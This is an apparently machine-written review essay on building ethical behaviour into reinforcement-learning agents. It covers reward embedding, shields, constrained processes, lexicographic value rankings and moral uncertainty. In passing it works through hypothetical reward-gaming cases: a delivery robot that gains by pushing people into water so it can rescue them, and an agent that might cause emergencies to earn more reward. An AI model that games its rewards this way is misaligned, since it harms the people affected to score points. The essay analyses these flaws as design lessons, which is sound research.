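Without ethical rewards, the weaker gatherer failed to survive in 60 per cent of the 50 test simulations. With them, both agents survived every time, whether the box held 1, 5 or 15 apples. The researchers then gave the agents the two rewards separately, using a learning algorithm that ranks one above the other. Both agents survived when the algorithm ranked the ethical reward first, but only the stronger one survived when it ranked the individual reward first. This result supports the worry about learners that receive the ethical reward separately.

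### Learners without a proof

Deep learning is a more serious limit because it lacks convergence proofs. Rodríguez Soto notes that a designer who uses it to build the environment cannot be sure that ethical behaviour is optimal there, and that even if the designer uses exact methods, a deep-learning agent may never reach the optimal policy. He expects convergence proofs eventually and thinks the theory for tabular methods has to come first. His theorems also leave out agents that observe only part of their surroundings, and he describes partial observation as common in large environments.

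The order of work is reasonable, but it leaves the most capable agents without a guarantee. The missing guarantee also weakens the case for using the smallest weight. A learner with no proof of convergence may stop just short of the optimum, so its designer has the most reason to set the weight well above the minimum.

### Forbidding instead of paying

A designer can also forbid bad conduct instead of making it less rewarding. In a constrained Markov decision process, each kind of harm has its own cost, separate from the reward, and the agent maximises its task reward while keeping each total cost within a set limit. In Dargasz's bridge world, pushing someone into the water and letting someone drown could each have a cost of 1. If both limits are 0 and the robot can reach a drowning person only by pushing somebody else aside, it may have no permissible action. Raising the limit for drownings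 to 1 prioritises not pushing.

Rodríguez-Soto and his colleagues argued in 2022 that constrained processes cannot express an ordering of objectives like theirs. This is true when a designer sets the limits without knowing what is achievable. "Break no norm" can be written as a cost limit of 0, but "earn as much praise as possible" doesn't specify a limit. However, their own algorithm can find one. It finds that the best ethical value in the civility game is 0.24, so a designer could then ask for the most task reward subject to an ethical value of at least 0.24. From the starting state, this describes the ethical-optimal policy. The difference is that an agent in an ethical environment can use any ordinary algorithm that converges, while a constrained agent needs one that handles constraints.

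A *shield* is stricter. It is a filter that stops forbidden actions before the agent carries them out, either by offering only permitted actions or by replacing a forbidden choice with a safe one. Emery Neufeld and colleagues, whose work Dargasz describes, built one that uses a theorem prover to check each action against written norms. The methods differ most while the agent is still learning:

| Method | While the agent learns | After it has learned |
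|---|---|---|
| Ethical environment | The agent can break norms and loses points when it does | Behaviour is ethical if the agent has reached an optimal policy |
| Constrained process | The agent can exceed the limits unless its algorithm prevents it | Costs stay within the limits if the agent has solved the constrained problem |
| Shield | The agent cannot take any action that the shield recognises as forbidden | The same protection continues, however badly the agent has learned |

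An agent in an ethical environment has to throw garbage to learn that doing so is penalized, which is harmless in a simulator but unacceptable on a street. But a shield requires a way to identify dangerous actions beforehand. The shield in Dargasz's robot was a neural network that estimated the risk of pushing someone and blocked any move it rated above 0.8. The network learned to estimate this risk over 30,000 short simulated trials with a penalty for pushing people, so this shield also depended on trial and error.

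Shields also cannot enforce every duty. Suppose that people who fall into the water cannot climb out but never drown. The robot ought to rescue them eventually, but there is no moment at which it has definitely failed to. Computer scientists call this kind of requirement, that something good eventually happens, a *liveness* property. Shields can enforce only *safety* properties, which rule out something bad. A reward for praiseworthy acts gives the robot an incentive to carry out the rescue, and discounting makes an earlier rescue worth more.

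### Reasons against rewards on the bridge

Dargasz proposes an architecture that treats the two kinds of duty separately. Her agent learns rules that connect facts to obligations, such as "if someone is in the water, rescue them". A "moral judge", which is a program in her experiments, corrects the agent when it overlooks a reason or ranks two reasons wrongly. A shield then enforces prohibitions, and a separate neural network takes control for rescues. In the experiment, the judge taught the agent that rescuing a drowning person takes priority over not pushing anyone off the bridge.

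She compared this agent with one trained in an ethical environment built with Rodríguez-Soto's algorithm. Each agent delivered the package in all 1,000 of its test episodes. The reason-based agent completed a rescue in all 631 episodes in which somebody ended up in the water, but it pushed people off the bridge 44 times, always when its two duties conflicted. The other agent completed a rescue in all 874 such episodes and pushed nobody.

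The reason-based agent made fewer rescues because it often delivered the package before anyone fell in, not because it let people drown. The reward-trained agent had learned where a person would fall, and waited there before making its delivery. It had also learned that it could let the person on the bridge walk on and still reach the water in time, so the conflict that led to the 44 pushes was avoidable. The judge's rule assumed that nobody knew how long a drowning person could stay afloat, but the reward-trained agent had in effect learned this from experience.

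The result supports Rodríguez-Soto's method and goes beyond his guarantee, because the agent used a neural network and its reported training weight of 3.45 was slightly below the 3.56 that Dargasz had calculated for all states. But the agent's success depended on regularities of one small world. Dargasz regards its anticipation of the fall as overfitting, since an agent that waits at a familiar spot has not learned a general duty to rescue.

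She also objects to reward-based ethics in general, citing Rodríguez-Soto's work as an example. She argues that rewards commit the designer to judging acts by their consequences, and that they settle moral conflicts through arithmetic that nobody controls directly. The first objection is only partly fair to him, because his penalties apply to the act of breaking a norm, whatever its consequences. Still, the agent adds up the penalties, so if no policy kept every norm, it would break one now to avoid breaking two soon afterwards.

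The second charge is stronger. The calculation for the bread thief also applies to the bridge, though Dargasz does not use this illustration. The robot loses 1 point for pushing a person and earns 1 for a rescue. At her discount factor of 0.9, pushing someone in and rescuing them one tick later yields −1 + 0.9 = −0.1, so the robot does better not to push. If a designer who wanted to encourage rescues raised their reward to 2, the same sequence would yield 0.8, and the robot would gain by pushing people in. A reliable shield would block the push with either reward.

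A designer could use a shield for prohibitions and rewards for good deeds, but would have to combine them during training. In another of Dargasz's tests, a person who never moved blocked one of two bridges. A robot that had learned its route without the shield kept trying to cross the blocked bridge once the shield was on, and failed to deliver the package in all 1,000 episodes. When it trained with the shield on, it took the other bridge and succeeded every time. If a city fitted shields to a company's finished robots, they might therefore avoid hurting people but fail to make their deliveries.

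## Ranking several values, and what critics say of the ranking

So far the agent has had one moral value in addition to its task. A self-driving car may have several, since it should avoid pedestrians and also spare its passengers a rough ride. Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues extended ethical embedding to such cases in a 2023 workshop paper, *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for guaranteeing alignment with multiple values*. Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and a larger group of colleagues followed it with a journal article, *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems* (2026).

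### The task becomes a value

The designer now starts from a *value system*, a set of moral values ranked from most to least important. Each value has its own reward, which is positive for praiseworthy acts, negative for blameworthy ones and 0 for the rest. The agent's task counts as another value, *achievement*, whose reward is the old R0. The name comes from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of ten basic human values, where achievement means personal success through competence. Achievement can rank anywhere except first, because the researchers hold that the end doesn't justify the means.

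Policies are then ranked in *lexicographic order*, like words in a dictionary. The policy with the most reward for the top value comes first, and the second value matters only if two policies tie on the first. An ethical policy is now one that comes first in this order.

Under the 2022 definition, an ethical policy sometimes did not exist. The new definition fixes this, because a finite environment always has a lexicographically best policy. The ranking would even stop the bread thief, provided the designer made respect for property a separate value and placed it above beneficence. But "ethical" is now a weaker standard, because the best available policy counts as ethical even if every available policy hurts somebody.

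### Finding weights for a ranking

The agent still receives a single reward, so the designer has to turn the ranking into weights. The 2023 paper gives an example with one state, four actions and three values, where v₃ ranks first, v₁ second and v₂ last. Here are the actions in lexicographic order:

| Action | v₁ | v₂ | v₃ | Score with weights 3, 1, 4 | Score with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
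| a₃ | 4 | 3 | 8 | 47 | 15 |
| a₂ | 1 | −2 | 8 | 33 | 7 |
| a₄ | 5 | 3 | 2 | 26 | 10 |
| a₁ | 5 | 4 | −1 | 15 | 8 |

Actions a₃ and a₂ tie on v₃, and a₃ scores higher on v₁. With weights of 3, 1 and 4, a₃ scores 3×4 + 1×3 + 4×8 = 47, the highest of the four, so an agent that maximises the weighted sum will choose it.

To prove that such weights exist in any finite environment, Rodríguez-Soto and colleagues begin with two values and use the same argument as for a single ethical weight. If the higher value's weight is above some threshold, no gain on the lower value makes up for a loss on the higher one. With more than two values, they merge the lower ones into a weighted sum and repeat the argument with that sum and the top value.

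The proof requires a finite environment. Suppose a car could exceed a safe speed by any amount x, gaining x points of achievement and losing x² points of safety. If safety has weight w, speeding increases the total reward whenever x is below 1/w. With a weight of 1,000, the car would speed only very slightly, but no weight would stop it from speeding altogether.

The algorithm again starts from the convex hull, but now selects the policy that comes first in the ranking. A *linear programme*, a standard method for minimising a total subject to linear conditions, then finds the weights. It fixes the weight of achievement at 1, keeps the others positive and requires the ethical policy to beat every other policy on the hull by a small margin. Among the weights that meet these conditions, it chooses those that give the ethical policy the lowest total reward, since the researchers assume that incentives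 use some of the designer's resources.

### Everything below first place

The weights 3, 1 and 4 happen to put all four actions in the right order. Equal weights also put a₃ first, but they put a₂ last when it should be second. Both sets of weights are solutions, because the theorem concerns only the best policy.

No weights could make the weighted sum match the ranking for every policy. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove that a single reward cannot reproduce a lexicographic order over all policies, except in trivial cases. The four actions show why, once the agent may also choose at random. An agent that picks a₃ half the time and a₄ half the time averages 5 on v₃, compared with 8 for a₂, so the ranking places this mixture below a₂. The weighted sum places it above, at 36.5 against 33. The 2023 paper also offers heavier weights of 10, 1 and 100,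 but the same problem then arises with a different mixture. An agent that chooses a₃ 95 per cent of the time and a₄ otherwise scores 813.5, while a₂ scores 808.

Skalse and Abate write about single rewards in general. They accept that the difficulty disappears if only the best policy matters, because any deterministic policy is optimal under some reward. They care how the other policies are ordered because learners in complex environments rarely find the best one. Rodríguez-Soto's guarantee covers only learners that do find it, so their result doesn't contradict him. But it is another reason to worry about deep learning, where an agent may settle on a policy that is preferable under the weights but not under the ranking.

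In this last comparison, though, the ranking looks less sensible than the weights. The mixture loses 0.3 points of v₃ and gains about 3 points of v₁ and 5 of v₂. Many people would accept that trade, but a lexicographic order rejects it however large the gains in v₁ and v₂ become. A car that puts safety strictly first should therefore never drive, because every journey on a real street carries some risk to pedestrians.

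### The car and the cost of more values

The car in the 2023 experiment avoids this problem because it can keep clear of pedestrians with certainty. It moves on a small grid at a speed of 0, 1 or 2 cells per tick. Two pedestrians walk around the grid, choosing at random which crosswalk to use and sometimes stopping. The car gains 14 points on arrival and loses 1 for each tick before that. It loses 10 points of safety for hitting a pedestrian and 10 points of comfort for driving over a bumpy area. Safety ranks first, comfort second and achievement last.

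The hull contained 14 policies. A policy optimised only for the car's task had an expected score of 10 for achievement, with penalties of 20 and 7.5 under the other two values. The ethical policy had no penalties and earned 6 for achievement. The linear programme returned weights of 1 for achievement, 0.75 for comfort and 0.55 for safety, and a Q-learning agent using these weights learned the ethical policy.

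Safety has the smallest weight and the highest rank, which confirms that these weights don't measure importance. The programme also doesn't single out the smallest possible weights for safety and comfort. The ethical policy scores 0 on both, so its total is 6 whatever those weights are, and 0.75 and 75 are equally good solutions. A designer worried about an imperfect learner could therefore raise both weights with no loss.

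The experiment is also a weak test of ranking. One policy was best for both safety and comfort, so swapping their order would have changed nothing. The 2026 article reports that the car's behaviour does change with the order of the values.

To measure computing time, the researchers used WalkRoom, a program that generates grids with one dimension per value. Each step along a dimension costs a penalty under that value. On grids seven cells wide, the average times were:

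| Values | States | Computing the hull | Ranking policies and finding weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2,401 | 6 seconds | 0.001 seconds |
| 5 | 16,807 | 49 seconds | 0.002 seconds |
| 6 | 117,649 | 12 minutes | 0.005 seconds |
| 7 | 823,543 | 4.8 hours | 0.013 seconds |

Each added value also multiplies the number of states by seven, which explains part of the increase, but going from six values to seven multiplied the time by 25. Almost every grid with more than seven values took over ten hours. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, point out that an agent based on Schwartz's theory would need ten objectives, and that most existing algorithms handle only a few efficiently.

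### What Knoks and Slavkovik object to

Knoks and Slavkovik, who discuss this method by name, first praise it for giving each value a separate reward. With a single moral reward, an action can be good or bad in only one respect, but real choices involve several. Going for a run, for example, is good for your health but uncomfortable while it lasts. They also compare the method favourably with a project that taught Pac-Man not to eat ghosts by combining moral penalties with points from the game, which left no purely moral standard for judging the result.

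The praise fits the designer's model better than it fits the agent. Knoks and Slavkovik describe an agent that maximises the reward for the highest-ranked value, then the next. Much like the Pac-Man agent, Rodríguez-Soto's agent still receives only the weighted sum, which includes achievement.

Knoks and Slavkovik mainly object that a fixed ranking gives each value the same relative importance in every situation. If you have promised to meet a friend for dinner and pass a drowning child on the way, the child's welfare matters more than the promise. They say the order may reverse in other situations. A child's grazed knee, for instance, would hardly excuse missing a friend's wedding.

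Rodríguez-Soto's texts suggest a reply. According to a footnote in the 2023 paper, ethicists consider the four principles of bioethics equally important at first sight, but people commonly put some above others depending on the application. A hospital robot and a car can thus have different rankings. The designer can also change the ranking without recomputing the hull, because it contains the best policy for every possible order. A new ranking requires repeating only the two quick steps in the last column of the table.

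This answers the objection for different applications but not for one agent at different moments. The same person may meet the drowning child and the grazed knee in a single afternoon, but a new ranking creates a new environment in which the agent has to learn again. The designer could try giving the grazed knee a very small reward, but under a strict ranking even a tiny gain for the higher value outweighs any promise. The designer could also let the weights vary with the situation. The theorem does not cover this, and an agent whose task carries more weight in an emergency might get more reward by causing one.

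Knoks and Slavkovik also deny that achievement is a moral value and place it in the domain of self-interest. Its presence on Schwartz's list doesn't make it moral, since people value many things that have nothing to do with morality. Calling it moral would be harmless if it always ranked last, because the agent would then do its task as well as morality allowed. But the 2023 rule only keeps it from ranking first. If it ranks second, an agent will sacrifice any amount of the third value to finish slightly sooner. Knoks and Slavkovik conclude that when the third value is a moral one, the designer has trained the agent to behave immorally at times.

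This criticism doesn't apply to the car experiment, which ranked achievement last. But if the only road to the destination has a bump in it, a car that ranks comfort above achievement will never move. Ranking achievement above comfort would fix this, and Knoks and Slavkovik need not object, because comfort is hardly a moral value either. The sensible rule seems to be that achievement must rank below every *moral* value. This change would be easy to make, since the algorithm accepts any order, but a car that puts safety first would still not leave the garage.

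### Not knowing the right ranking

All of this assumes that somebody knows the correct order. Gabriel's point about moral disagreement applies to ranking values as well as choosing them. Ecoffet and Lehman's *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) starts instead from a designer who is unsure which ethical theory is right and has a degree of belief, or *credence*, in each.

The obvious approach is to multiply each theory's rewards by its credence and add them up, but this requires a common scale. In one of their examples, a runaway trolley is heading for a crowd. The agent can push a large man onto the track to stop it, divert it towards two people, or do nothing. A utilitarian theory counts everyone harmed, while a duty-based theory counts only harm that the agent causes and judges pushing especially harshly:

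| | Push the man | Divert the trolley | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian theory, ten people in the crowd | −1 | −2 | −10 |
| Duty-based theory | −4 | −1 | 0 |

With a credence of one half in each theory, the averages are −2.5, −1.5 and −5, so the agent diverts the trolley. Multiplying the duty-based scores by 100 would not change the preferences they express, but the agent would then do nothing.

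Ecoffet and Lehman's *variance voting* divides each theory's scores by how widely they vary, so the choice of units doesn't affect the result. For the scores above, it diverts the trolley in both cases. In their simulations, it chose this compromise when the two credences were similar. They also tested *Nash voting*, in which a separate learner for each theory casts votes from a fixed budget. This method almost never compromised, and the outcome was the one favored by the theory with the higher credence.

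Variance voting has a different defect. When the researchers added a "doomsday" option that was never the best choice under either theory, the agent's decisions about the trolley changed. Doomsday scored so badly under the utilitarian theory that the differences between the other options became small by comparison.

Some defect is unavoidable, because Arrow's theorem, a central result on voting, states that a deterministic voting rule must be a dictatorship if it respects unanimous preferences and is unaffected by irrelevant options. A lexicographic ranking meets both conditions, and it is a dictatorship, since the top value decides and the others only break ties. It also needs no common scale, because the linear programme adapts the weights to whatever units the designer used. These are advantages for a designer who is sure of the ranking, but a designer who is only 51 per cent sure has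 to build the same agent as one who is certain.

Rodríguez-Soto's environments could accommodate some uncertainty. Ecoffet and Lehman note that once the variances are fixed, variance voting is equivalent to training on one weighted sum with the Sarsa algorithm. Each theory's weight is its credence divided by the spread of its scores. A designer could use these weights instead of those from the linear programme. But the spread depends on the agent's behaviour, so the designer would have to work out the weights and the behaviour together. Relying on Sarsa would also limit the owner's choice of learning algorithm.

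### Postponing the choice

Vamplew and colleagues prefer to keep the rewards separate. They cite Rodríguez-Soto's 2022 paper only as an example of balancing values, but their argument counts against merging rewards before the agent learns. An agent trained on one reward has to be retrained when its user or the user's priorities change, whereas an agent that has learned a set of policies can switch immediately. Ecoffet and Lehman get similar flexibility by training their agent on many different credences, so that the designer can adjust them later. In *Multi-objective reinforcement learning* (2024), a survey of the field from an ethical perspective, Deschamps, Chaput and Matignon classify Rodríguez-Soto's multi-value method as norm-following but neither user-centred nor adaptable.

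Weighted sums also handle fairness badly. In an example from Deschamps and colleagues, a delivery truck serves two clients and its owner wants to neglect neither. If one client's deliveries have a higher weight, the truck scores highest by serving only that client. If the weights are equal, splitting the deliveries scores no better than ignoring one client. Vamplew and colleagues describe rules that reward balance, such as the generalised Gini function, which gives the most weight to whoever is worst off. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, benefits of 4 and 4 score 4, while benefits of 1 and 9 score 3.4.

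This limitation affects designers who want a balance between values, but not lexicographic policies, which always lie on the convex hull. Rodríguez-Soto has since written for those designers too. In *Bridging the Gap between Value Alignment and Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Rodriguez-Soto, Osman and Sabater-Mir (2025) say it is difficult to define a function that correctly represents preferences between values. They simulated a firefighter at a burning building with four people inside and two values: professionalism, which favours following the rules, and proximity, which favours the needs of the community. Their program found 50 protocols in which doing better on one value would mean doing worse on the other. The fire department would choose among them.

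The choice is serious. The protocol that scores highest on proximity gets 0.74 on that value and 0.48 on professionalism. It first sends the firefighter in to evacuate people, in poor visibility and without the equipment ready, which causes an injury. Another protocol, which the researchers evaluated separately, assesses the scene and puts out the fire before evacuating anyone. It scores 0.12 on proximity and 0.83 on professionalism.

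Letting the department choose a protocol answers the complaint about fixed rankings but gives up part of the original method. The protocols are for people to learn, so nobody has to convert the chosen one into a single reward. If a machine had to learn it, a designer could create that reward by weighting the two values, but only if the protocol lay on the convex hull, and some good compromises don't lie there. The designer could still reward the agent for each action the protocol prescribes, but the values would no longer determine the reward.

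A fire department also has many members, who may disagree. Researchers have begun to extend value learning like that of Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues from individuals to whole societies by grouping people with similar preferences. In *Aggregating value systems for decision support*, Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues, including López-Sánchez and Rodríguez-Aguilar, study how to combine different people's value systems.

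Turning learned weights into a ranking would discard much of the information in them. Somebody who gives safety 51 per cent of the weight and comfort 49 would be treated as accepting any discomfort for the slightest gain in safety. A group may not have a ranking at all. Suppose one person ranks safety above comfort above ecology, another ranks comfort above ecology above safety, and a third ranks ecology above safety above comfort. Two of the three prefer safety to comfort, two prefer comfort to ecology, and two prefer ecology to safety. Majority voting then produces a cycle, so the algorithm has no top value to start from.
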